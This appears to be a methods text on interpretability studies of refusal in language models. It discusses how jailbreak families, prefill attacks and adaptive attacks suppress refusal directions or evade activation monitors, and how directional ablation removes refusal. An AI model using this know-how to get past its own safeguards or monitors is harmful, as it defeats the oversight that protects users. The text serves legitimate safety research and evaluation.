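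This kind of cleaning is called decontamination. Chang and colleagues looked for 8-grams, runs of eight consecutive tokens, that appeared in both an instruction and a test prompt. They removed the instruction if the shared runs covered more than half of the tokens in either text, or if the two texts were identical. Suppose each word is one token and a 200-word test prompt contains the full 12-word instruction "Write a short poem about the sea for my sister's birthday card". The shared runs cover 6 percent of the test prompt but 100 percent of the instruction, so a check of the test prompt's share alone would miss the match. Checking both texts matters for jailbreak prompts, which often wrap a short request in a long text.

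The rule can still miss reworded prompts. Changing "sea" to "ocean" leaves six matching words before the change and five after it, so the two versions share no run of eight. An instruction of fewer than eight tokens contains no run of eight, so only the test for identical texts can catch a copy of it.

Looser matching rules can remove too much training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes this problem in the development of a filter for harmful prompts. The first rule compared runs of four characters and removed 92 to 96 percent of the candidate training texts, since almost any two texts share some short strings. The developers switched to runs of three words, but a stricter version of that rule removed too many harmless Russian examples that shared a topic with harmful ones. Those examples help stop a classifier from treating a topic as proof of harm.

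After training, the developers searched the training data again for test prompts. They first tested the search by planting test prompts in the data, and it found all of them, even with a fifth of the text cut off. The search also found overlap for 21.3 percent of the 1,964 prompts in Aegis-2.0, one of the test sets that the earlier cleaning was meant to protect. These included 176 word-for-word copies. A count of the overlap that remains after cleaning is therefore more useful than a statement that the data was decontaminated.

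### What should the harmful prompts be compared with?

A difference in means captures every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, including trivial ones. Chang and colleagues computed a "harm direction" at the last token of each instruction. Of the instructions used to estimate it, 84 percent of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19 percent of the harmless ones. In 71 of 75 separately pretrained models, the identity of the final token explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation along the direction. They concluded that they couldn't use the harm direction as a comparison for the refusal direction. Holding out more prompts from the same collections would not have exposed the fault, because those prompts would have had the same difference in endings.

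Varying two properties of prompts independently can show which one a model responds to. Kwon tested Qwen2.5-1.5B this way, varying whether prompts were harmful and whether they sounded alarming, with 120 prompts in each of the four groups. The harmful prompts were AdvBench requests with or without words from a trigger list. The harmless ones came from XSTest, whose prompts sound alarming, and Alpaca, whose prompts don't. Kwon fixed the word list and the labels before looking at any outcomes.

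| Prompts | Refusal rate | Mean harm-probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, plain wording | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, plain wording | 8% | 0.035 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two harmful groups, because they come from the same source. The model refused every request in both groups, so trigger words could not have raised the refusal rate. Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less often, and the rates were 66 percent with trigger words and 59 percent without. Kwon treats this 7-point gap as a small but real effect, but with 120 prompts per group it is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

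Among the harmless prompts, alarming wording seems to raise refusals from 8 to 59 percent, but the prompts with and without it come from different collections, so Kwon treats the difference as an upper limit on the effect of wording. The probe scores show that the probe doesn't depend on the listed words, but AdvBench requests without those words still have AdvBench's style. The low scores on harmful XSTest prompts suggest that this style matters.

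The test nevertheless led Kwon to withdraw an earlier conclusion. In an analysis on XSTest, the cosine between a direction for harm and a direction for refusal was only about 0.1, which Kwon took to mean that refusal depends on something separate from harm. But many refusals in that data were responses to harmless prompts that sounded alarming, so the refusal direction partly reflected the wording.

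Another approach is to pair every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one should then cancel the topic and leave whatever distinguishes harm or refusal. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, found that this didn't work on the one model tested. Removing topic-matched directions left refusal almost unchanged, whereas removing directions computed against a general pool of harmless prompts could eliminate it. Each setting had only ten test prompts, but the difference between nine or ten refusals and none is too large to be explained by chance.

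Petrov's explanation is that topic makes up most of the difference between unmatched sets, and that the vector remaining without it is about ten times shorter, too short to affect the model. This can be right only if the vectors kept their original lengths. Arditi and colleagues' directional ablation first scales the direction to length 1, so a short difference in means removes just as much as a long one. Petrov doesn't report whether the experiment included that step.

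A short difference is also harder to estimate. In the earlier example with 128 prompts per class and independent scatter, the noise was $8s$ long. With a true gap of $10s$, the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.78 with the true one, but with a gap of $1s$ the cosine is only 0.12. Matching removes some of the scatter, so the loss of accuracy would be smaller in practice. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation. Petrov compared the directions with the differences between 18 pairs of requests, where each pair had one refused and one answered request on the same topic. One version of the matched directions captured about 60 percent of those differences, far more than noise would.

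The unmatched directions captured about 69 percent, which also makes it hard to accept Petrov's description of the matched directions as purer. A third possibility is that the model refuses partly because it represents certain subjects as dangerous. Harmless questions about hacking would then activate some of the same mechanisms as harmful ones, and matching would subtract part of the cause of refusal along with the topic. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

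Researchers can estimate a direction on one set of prompts and test it on another. For example, they can compute the direction from a broad contrast, which may give a stronger signal, and then check it on pairs of prompts matched on topic. If the direction mainly tracks topic, both prompts in a pair will have similar projections onto it.

### Keeping only the requests that a model refuses

Researchers often filter out harmful requests that the model answers without any intervention, because those requests can't show whether removing a refusal direction stops refusals. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model refused all 100 harmful estimation requests and all 100 test requests, so compliance started at zero. When they steered the model against the refusal direction and let it write new reasoning,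 compliance rose to 94 percent. The test requests came from JailbreakBench, which is only partly a new source, because a little under half of its requests come from AdvBench and from TDC2023 or HarmBench, which Yang and colleagues also used for estimation. The 94 percent figure applies only to requests that the model would normally refuse.

Filtering matters more for a model with weaker safeguards. SmolLM2 refuses 63 percent of Kwon's plain harmful requests. Suppose an intervention makes it answer 57 of the 63 requests it had refused out of 100. The success rate is 90 percent on the filtered set, while the share answered on the full set rises from 37 to 94 percent. Comparing models is harder if each has its own filter, because the model with weaker safeguards is then tested only on the requests most likely to provoke a refusal. A fairer comparison uses the requests that all the models refuse,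 and also reports the results on the full set.

If researchers keep only the harmful prompts that the model refuses and the harmless prompts that it answers, harm and refusal coincide exactly, and no analysis of these prompts can distinguish them. The discarded prompts, harmful ones that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, could distinguish them, so they are worth keeping as a separate test set.

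If the model samples its answers at random, the answers used to select prompts should not also be used to measure the result. Chang and colleagues tested whether the prompts on which one model most often failed to refuse also worked on another. They used half of the first model's answers to pick the tenth of prompts with the highest failure rate, then measured its failure rate on those prompts with the other half, so that luck in the selection did not inflate the measured rate.

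### When is a test set used up?

A test set no longer gives an unbiased estimate once its results have changed the experiment. Running the test once and reporting the outcome, good or bad, does no harm. Trying several versions of an ablation on the test prompts and reporting the best one inflates the result, as searching over candidate directions does. If each version really leaves 30 percent of refusals and the versions' errors are independent, then on 100 prompts the best of five will appear to leave about 25 percent, and the best of 20 about 21 percent.

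Arditi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both reported results on JailbreakBench. A researcher who adopts a method because it did well there can't treat those requests as held out, even if they have never run them. The same requests may still be good test prompts for an unrelated question, such as whether a probe can identify a prompt's language.

New prompts make it possible to test a claim again, but the result shows only whether the claim holds for prompts like the new ones. In one of Kwon's experiments, adding a harm direction restored refusal in 48 percent of cases under an attack that otherwise removes it, compared with 14 percent for a random direction of the same size. Kwon had chosen the layer and strength using prompts that overlapped with the test prompts. In a rerun, Kwon kept the same layer and strength but computed the direction from 200 AdvBench requests and tested it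 on 100 others. The rates were 42 and 13 percent, so overlap between the test prompts and the prompts used to compute the direction explains little of the effect. All 300 requests came from AdvBench, so the rerun is a split within one dataset, although Kwon describes it as off-distribution.

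## What do jailbreak prompts test that ordinary held-out prompts do not?

Models nearly always refuse plain requests that are harmful and answer those that aren't, so testing on prompts from a new source or topic can't show whether a direction tracks harm or refusal. A successful jailbreak prompt separates the two, because the request is still harmful but the model answers it.

Jailbreaks can be grouped into families that each use broadly the same method. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to a human reader, that an attacker adds to the end of a request. Other attacks give the model a persona, reword the request persuasively, or disguise it as code or in another language. A prefill attack supplies the first words of the model's answer and leaves the request unchanged.

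### Three accounts of the same direction

Suppose a researcher computes a direction from plain harmful and harmless requests, and new harmful requests also project far along it at the end of the prompt. The direction might carry perceived harm, meaning the model's internal assessment of the request. It might carry the decision to refuse. Or it might only track wording typical of the datasets that harmful requests come from. These accounts predict different projections:

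| Prompt | Perceived harm | Decision to refuse | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Successful jailbreak | High, unless the attack disguises the harm | Low | High if the request keeps its original words, lower if the attack rewrites it |
| Failed jailbreak | High | High | The same as for a successful jailbreak of the same kind |
| Harmless request in the same wrapping | Low | Low if the model answers, high if it refuses | Low, unless the wrapping itself resembles the harmful dataset |

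A low projection on successful jailbreaks fits the decision account, but it also fits a wording account if the attack rewrote the request. Adding failed attempts with the same attack helps separate the two accounts, because the wording is then similar in both groups and only the model's behaviour differs. Only the decision account predicts a gap in projection between the successful and failed attempts.

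Perceived harm is harder to separate from the model's decision. If an attack works by making a request look innocent, perceived harm will be lower in the successful cases, so the harm and decision accounts again make the same prediction. Attacks that leave the harm obvious are better for telling the two accounts apart.

### The suffix experiment

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their 13 models. They took 128 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench and HarmBench that the model normally refuses, and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token of the prompt and the refusal direction. For comparison, they did the same with 128 harmless Alpaca instructions that the model answers.

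The similarity was high for the plain harmful instructions and stayed high with a random suffix, but it fell to about the level of the harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. Any suffix lengthens the prompt and puts odd tokens just before the point of measurement, so the random suffixes are needed to check whether the fall was a side effect of adding text.

To see how the fall came about, Arditi and colleagues projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. With the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed much less, and at the last token their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix. A random suffix did not cause the same shift in attention.

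The decision account predicts this result, but the attention finding makes the result weaker evidence for that account. If these heads stop attending to the instruction, less information about its harm and wording reaches the last token. Activity along the direction could therefore fall there whether the direction tracks the decision to refuse, the instruction's harm or its wording. The experiment also doesn't include harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix, or compare instructions on which the suffix worked with those on which it failed. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that studying one suffix on one model doesn't fully explain how such attacks work.

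### An earlier result that seems to conflict

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Representation Engineering* that attacks leave a model's representation of harmfulness intact. They computed a direction in Vicuna-13B from 64 harmful AdvBench instructions and 64 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. The direction separated new harmful and harmless instructions with over 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent under both a hand-written attack that got past the model's refusals about half the time and an adversarial suffix that nearly always did. They concluded that the model still detects the harm and complies for some reason other than failing to detect it.

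Arditi and colleagues point out that this conflicts with their own finding. The two experiments used different models, suffixes and directions, any of which could explain the difference. Arditi and colleagues also measured how strongly their direction was expressed, while Zou and colleagues measured how well theirs sorted prompts.

An invented example shows how both results could hold for the same direction. Suppose harmless prompts project to 0 on average and harmful ones to 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A suffix then lowers the harmful average to 3, which shrinks the gap by 70 percent. If the threshold moves to 1.5, halfway between the new averages, accuracy is still 93 percent. If it stays at 5, the midpoint for plain prompts, nearly all the harmful prompts fall below it and accuracy drops to about 51 percent.

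The suffix might also lower every projection, whatever the request. If it moved harmless prompts from 0 to −7, the gap would still be 10 and the direction would sort prompts as well as before, provided that both classes carried the suffix and the cut moved with them. The harmful prompts would still look as if they had lost most of their harm signal. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can compare the gap with and without the wrapping:

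$$\Delta = \big(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful, wrapped}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless, wrapped}}\big) - \big(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful, plain}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless, plain}}\big),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average projection. In the first case $\Delta$ is $3 - 10 = -7$, so the attack has removed most of the distinction. In the second it is $10 - 10 = 0$, so the attack has moved both classes together. Random suffixes can't settle this, because the question is what this particular suffix does to a harmless request.

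### Harmfulness and refusal at different token positions

Another possibility is that the model represents harm and refusal separately, and that attacks can change one without the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two token positions in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last of the fixed markers that follow it, where Arditi and colleagues had measured the suffix's effect.

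At each position, Zhao and colleagues computed one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They scored each remaining prompt by its cosine similarity to the first average minus its similarity to the second. They then applied this score to the prompts that most experiments discard, which are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

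At the end of the instruction, these prompts mostly grouped by harm. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to other harmless ones. At the final marker, the prompts grouped by whether the model answered or refused, though in Llama 2 this change appeared only in the later layers. The markers also affect behaviour directly. When Zhao and colleagues removed them, the refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 100 to 85 percent in Llama 2, from 96 to 59 percent in Llama 3 and from 98 to 81 percent in Qwen2.

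They then computed a difference in means at each position and tested the two directions on a task where harm and refusal call for opposite replies. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly". So the harmfulness direction seems to affect the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction seems to affect whether the reply is negative or affirmative.

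On ordinary requests the two directions are harder to tell apart. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made the model refuse up to 94 percent of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 percent. Counting only refusals would have made the two directions look almost equivalent. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

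On jailbreak prompts, the refusal and harmfulness scores often diverged. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score stayed high for some of the prompts. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the harmfulness score negative too, which may mean the model represented the request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues argue that jailbreaks may resemble harmless prompts at the final marker simply because the model is about to answer both.

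This would reconcile the two earlier results, since Arditi and colleagues measured a refusal signal, which the suffix suppressed, while Zou and colleagues measured a harm signal, which remained. The explanation is plausible, and Zhao and colleagues came close to testing it directly by measuring both signals under suffix attacks. But they used neither of the original models, and no experiment has yet combined the original suffix, both directions and harmless controls.

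### Three attacks, three internal patterns

Later evidence suggests that no single pattern covers all jailbreaks. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed harmfulness and refusal directions at the same two positions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured three families of successful jailbreaks, which used a persona, an automated rewording of the request, or a disguise as a coding task.

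| Attack family | Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, refusal | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low | Moderate to high on both, nearer to plain harmful requests |
| Rewording | Below zero | High | Moderate to high on both, further from plain harmful requests |
| Coding task | Low | Low | Low on both, like harmless requests |

The persona attack on Llama fits the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found for templates. The coding task fits a model that doesn't represent the request as harmful. The rewording attack is hard to explain on the decision account, because the refusal direction is active at the end of the prompt and the model still complies. Chua and colleagues report that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their own measurements of rewording on Llama contradict this. In Qwen, neither persona nor rewording attacks fully suppress it.

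The choice of layer may explain part of this. The patterns in the table come from layer 27 of Llama's 32, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers, including this one, from their search. They selected their direction for the closely related Llama-3 8B from layer 12, and Chua and colleagues found that the similarity between harmfulness and refusal peaks at around that depth in Llama-3.1-8B. Two studies can therefore use "the refusal direction" to mean rather different things. At a layer where the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide, there may be no clear answer to which of them an attack suppresses.

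Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer. Harmful answers to persona and rewording attacks had average activations much like those of other harmful answers. They interpret this as the model recognising the harm while it writes. A simpler explanation is that any harmful text might project onto the answer-side harmfulness direction, whether or not the model recognises the harm, because they computed that direction by contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones.

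Their follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the patterns on the prompt side are meaningful. They trained the models so that harmful prompts would activate both directions together. If the measurements are right, this should help most against attacks that leave one of the signals in place. In Llama, the success rate of the rewording attack fell from 47 to 6 percent, but the coding attack's rate fell only from 35 to 29 percent. In Qwen, the rewording attack's rate fell from 75 to 14 percent and the coding attack's from 42 to 34 percent.

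### Building an adversarial test set

If families differ this much internally, new prompts from a familiar family are a weak test. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs* (2024) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, using the ten most effective attacks. It left each attack out of training in turn and tested the probes on that attack. Mean accuracy was typically under 70 percent, and many probes did worse than random guessing. A Mistral model without safety training was an exception.

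A probe can do worse than guessing on a new attack if some feature correlates with success in the training attacks and with failure in the new one. For example, long prompts might succeed more often in one family and less often in another. As with templates, a random split would hide this. The test should hold out whole families, since two persona templates by different writers are still versions of the same attack.

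Researchers then need to compare successful attacks with failed ones, which is difficult when the sample is small and mixed, as it was in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) traced how internal features of Llama 2 7B influence one another and compared the resulting networks for 30 pairs of clean and attack prompts. One of four measures, the change in the strongest paths through the network, correlated with whether the attack succeeded ($r = 0.46$, $p = 0.01$).

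Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so relabelling a single answer could change the result. One of the four answers counted as successes began like a refusal before moving on to technical content, and a different judge might not have counted it. The attacks were also of several kinds, so any difference between successes and failures could come from the kind of attack. The clean prompts don't provide a good baseline either. One pair matched a question about photosynthesis with an attack prompt unrelated to plants, so the networks would have differed even without an attack. Wagle and colleagues analysed 500 additional pairs, but the larger number doesn't remove this flaw if those pairs also differ in topic.

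A prefill attack made Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 97 of 100 harmful requests, which left too few refusals to compare with the answers, so Kwon weakened the attack. The model then refused 41 requests and answered 29. A harm probe at layer 12 predicted which requests the model would refuse, with an AUC of 0.63. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted refusal no better than chance. With so few prompts, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.07, so 0.63 is just under two standard errors above chance. The AUC at the best layer was 0.72, but picking the best layer inflates that figure.

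Even when researchers use only one attack, the requests it succeeds on may be milder than those it fails on, or cover different topics. If researchers run every request with several versions of the attack, they can compare a success and a failure on the same request. They have to collect these outcomes separately for each model, because a jailbreak that works on one may fail on another, even if both had the same training.

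Tests should apply the same jailbreak transformations to harmless requests as to harmful ones. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) does this in a multilingual test set. It pairs each of 385 AdvBench requests with a harmless version made by replacing the harmful phrases, and human reviewers checked that length and sentence structure stayed the same. Both versions then went through four transformations in 18 languages (ordinary translation, translation of only the words that differ between the two versions, a change of script, and repeated machine translation), which produced 55,440 prompts. Any change in activations caused by the transformation itself should appear in both versions and cancel when they are compared.

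The pairs helped distinguish two ways refusal can fail. For several languages with moderate amounts of training data, a probe could still separate translated harmful requests from their harmless partners, although the models often answered the harmful ones. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models represent the harm but that the signal projects too weakly onto the refusal direction. Changing the script, by contrast, seems to damage the harm signal itself. Ifebi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from English prompts, so a low projection could also mean that the direction fits other languages less well, though they cite earlier work in which refusal directions transferred between languages.

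Combining families into one average can hide such differences. Zhao and colleagues used the average harmfulness score across layers as a detector and counted how many successful jailbreaks it classed as harmful:

| Attack family | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Jailbreak templates | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
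| Unweighted average | 80.5% | 85.3% | 76.2% |

The detector misses most persuasive prompts in Llama 2 and nearly half of the template prompts in Qwen2. The averages hide these failures because they show a similar, modest weakness in all three models. A pooled figure also depends on how many prompts each family contributes, so a researcher could raise it by adding more suffix prompts. Because the table covers only harmful prompts, it doesn't show whether a score of 100 percent for templates means that the detector detects the harm or that it flags anything in a template.

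### Could the attack have changed the measurement?

A language model processes text from left to right, and a token can influence only the activations at its own position and later ones. Some measurements therefore can't change under some attacks, whatever the model is doing:

| Where the attack text sits | Activations it can change |
|---|---|
| Before the request | Those on the request, the closing markers and the answer |
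| After the request | Those on the added text, the closing markers and the answer |
| Within the request, as rewording | Those from the first changed word onwards |
| At the start of the answer | Only those on the answer |

Kwon's prefill attack falls in the last row. The attack nearly eliminated refusals by Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a harm probe at the last token of the prompt still gave the answered requests an average score of 0.975. The model computes that activation before it reaches any of the attack text, so the activation is identical with and without the attack, and the high score is not evidence that the harm representation survives it. Kwon acknowledges this and describes the survival as structural rather than measured.

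The same applies to Kwon's finding that a monitor on the prompt flags every attacked request with no false alarms on Alpaca instructions. This result measures only the monitor's accuracy on plain requests. It supports the practical point that a prefill attack can't evade a monitor placed before the answer, but it gives no reason to expect the monitor to withstand attacks that change the prompt. To learn what a prefill does inside the model, researchers have to measure or intervene on the answer, as Kwon did in separate patching experiments.

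With suffix attacks, a less obvious version of the mistake is to read activations at the last word of the original request, where the suffix cannot affect them. The measurement has to come from the suffix or a later position. A simple check is to run the same request with and without the attack and confirm that the activations differ before interpreting how much of the signal remains.

### Fixed attacks and attacks made with knowledge of the method

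All of these experiments used attacks designed to make a model comply, not to evade a harm probe or lower a particular projection. An adversarial suffix optimised for compliance can succeed without removing the harm signal. A signal that persists under such a suffix might still disappear under one optimised to remove it.

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the method under test. For example, an attacker might know which direction and layer a monitor reads, and search for prompts that keep the reading low while the model still gives a harmful answer. The rewording attack in Chua and colleagues' tests adjusts to the model's replies but does not use their directions, so it is not adaptive in this sense. They say that they did not test attacks designed around their training method, and that such tests are necessary before making strong claims about deployment.

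Whether a study needs adaptive attacks depends on its claim. A fixed set of jailbreak prompts is enough to test claims about existing attacks, such as "this suffix lowers the projection in Qwen 1.8B" or a comparison of how three known jailbreak families affect a model. It can't support the claim "this monitor catches jailbreaks", because that claim is about attackers who will respond to the monitor.

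Statistics for a fixed set also don't carry over to a determined attacker. If a monitor catches all of 100 independent attack prompts, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 percent for prompts of that kind. At a failure rate of 3 percent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will get through at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95.$$

An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

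Testing a general claim about mechanism can also require an adaptive search. For example, the claim that a model never refuses unless a particular direction is active covers prompts nobody has written yet, and one counterexample would refute it. A researcher can search for prompts that lower the projection onto that direction without stopping refusal, or for prompts that leave it high while the model complies. The rewording attack on Llama has already produced some of the latter by accident, at least at layer 27.

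A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the attacker may have been weak. The report should state what the attacker knew, which activations they could read and how many attempts they made. It should also include a positive control, a monitor with a known weakness that the same search should find. If the researcher changes the direction, layer or threshold in response to a successful attack, the attacker needs to attack the new version too.

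## What counts as a successful ablation?

If a model stops refusing once a direction is gone, refusal depended on that direction under the conditions of the test. Those conditions include more than the requests themselves. Arditi and colleagues tested ablated models on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer puts before the conversation. HarmBench's own classifier judged whether each answer did what the harmful request asked. These are the percentages that did:

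| Model | Unmodified, default system prompt | Ablated, default system prompt | Ablated, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2 70B hardly seems to need the direction to refuse when the default prompt is present, but most of its refusals seem to depend on the direction when the prompt is removed. Both conclusions are right for their own setting, but neither supports a claim about refusal in Llama-2 generally.

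Llama-2's default prompt tells it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says only that it is a helpful assistant. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because giving Llama-2's prompt to Qwen 7B lowered the figure only from 79.2 to 75.5 percent. Arditi and colleagues also tried 12 system prompt settings on both 7B models. Llama-2 averaged 30.0 percent (standard deviation 23.3) and Qwen averaged 76.7 percent (standard deviation 5.9). One setting had no system prompt, and Llama-2 averaged only about 25 percent across the other 11.

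The chat templates that Arditi and colleagues used contain no system prompt, so they probably estimated the direction without one. Llama-2 might refuse along a somewhat different direction when the system prompt is present, or its training to follow instructions might give it a separate mechanism for refusing. A researcher could recompute the direction with the system prompt included and ablate the new direction instead. If refusals then disappeared, the original direction was a poor estimate for this setting. If they persisted, a separate mechanism would be more likely.

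### Why refusal can survive an ablation

An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that works. The direction may play no part in refusal, or another part of the model may compensate for its removal.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model completes facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer (the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities). The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer removes its direct effect and might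 also disrupt later layers.

This happened because later layers compensated. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, which they named the hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the logit. At that rate, a layer that contributes 10 points to the logit would appear to contribute only 3.

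The experiment covered only whole layers in one model doing one task, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the same happens with individual features. The result is still a good reason not to treat a weak ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different explanation of such results. It argues that a later component always offsets part of an earlier one's effect, and that deleting the earlier one also removes this offset. Suppose an early component adds 10 points and a later one subtracts 70 percent of that, which leaves 3. Once the early component is deleted, the later one has nothing to subtract from, so the total falls by 3 instead of 10. The model appears to have repaired itself, although no part of it took over the deleted component's work.

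In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other during ordinary use in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their contributions. When they scaled one layer's contribution from zero to double its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. This fits constant opposition better than a backup that switches on after damage. But when they removed the contribution completely, the next layer's output shifted partly in the direction of the missing contribution, as a repair mechanism's would. Patrawala and colleagues caution that this state never occurs in normal use, and that the shift may be unrelated to the usual correction.

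Under either explanation, the component matters in the intact model even if removing it changes little. But the result counts against a strict claim that the component is necessary, because the model works almost as well without it.

Ablating a direction at every layer also removes whatever later layers write back along it, but the model can still compensate along other directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes deliberately training models to refuse through several directions. Its method ablates all the refusal directions found so far while training continues, which pushes the model to develop a new, independent one. If the training works, ablating any single direction should leave refusal largely intact, even though each direction can cause refusal.

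Ablating the suspected directions separately and then together tests whether they are redundant. For example, if the refusal rate falls from 95 percent to 92 without direction A, to 93 without direction B, and to 10 without both, then neither direction is necessary, because either one is enough to keep the rate near 95 percent.

The other route may be the model's written reasoning rather than its activations. Yang and colleagues steered a reasoning model to 94 percent compliance, but only when they let it write new reasoning. With the reasoning from an unsteered run held fixed, the same steering reached at most 39 percent, and with no reasoning it reached 70 percent. Reasoning written under steering produced 48 percent compliance even after they turned the steering off. The written reasoning therefore accounts for some of the refusal, at least in this model. A researcher who held it fixed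 could wrongly conclude that the direction has little influence.

### What should replace the removed part?

No experiment simply removes a component, because later layers still need some value in its place. The choice of value affects the result:

| Kind of ablation | Replacement value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The component may never output anything close to zero |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of reference prompts | The result depends on the reference prompts |
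| Resample | The component's output on another prompt | Brings in information from that prompt, and results vary between prompts |
| Optimal | The constant that harms the model's predictions least | The researcher has to fit the constant |
| Directional | Zero along one direction, with the rest unchanged | Zero may be far from the usual values along that direction |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. All components share the residual stream, so an unusual value from one that doesn't matter for the task can disrupt others that do. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is more aggressive than mean ablation. The study tried to reduce a model to the parts that one task needs, and it had to keep more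 parts to maintain performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

An ablation can therefore harm performance both by removing information that the component supplied and by inserting a value that doesn't fit the prompt, which can disrupt the rest of the model's computation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that this disruption accounts for most of the measured damage under the older methods. It proposes replacing the component's output with whichever constant keeps the model's performance highest. By this account, zero ablation overstates a component's importance, while compensation by other components has the opposite effect.

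Directional ablation has the same problem as zero ablation, but along a single direction. In the invented example from the start, the averages are $(4, 6)$ for harmful requests and $(1, 2)$ for harmless ones, so their components along the direction are 7.2 and 2.2. Ablation sets the component to 0, which is 2.2 below the harmless average. This overshoot is small, but if the components were 107.2 and 102.2, ablation would shift every activation by about 100 units to remove a difference of 5.

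Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, ran into this problem with Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which has a different design from the models in the original refusal experiment. Directional ablation made it produce strings of digits and word fragments. When they inspected the activations, they found that the intervention was much stronger in this model than in Llama 2. Their correction sets the component to its average on harmless prompts, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$, instead of zero:

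$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}) + \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}).$$

This correction is called affine because it measures the component from a chosen reference point instead of zero. In the small example, the correction adds $2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ to the ablated activation $(0.8, -0.6)$, which gives $(2.12, 1.16)$. With this change, the RWKV model answered coherently and no longer refused.

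The corrected version is also more useful because it shows what the model would do if this one component had its average value for harmless requests. The result still depends on which harmless prompts define that average and on the choice of layer. Marshall and colleagues intervened at one layer near the middle of each model, which they chose by looking at the outputs, and they report that intervening at a badly chosen layer had no effect or produced nonsense.

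Had they only counted refusal phrases, the nonsense from the RWKV model would have looked like a perfect result.

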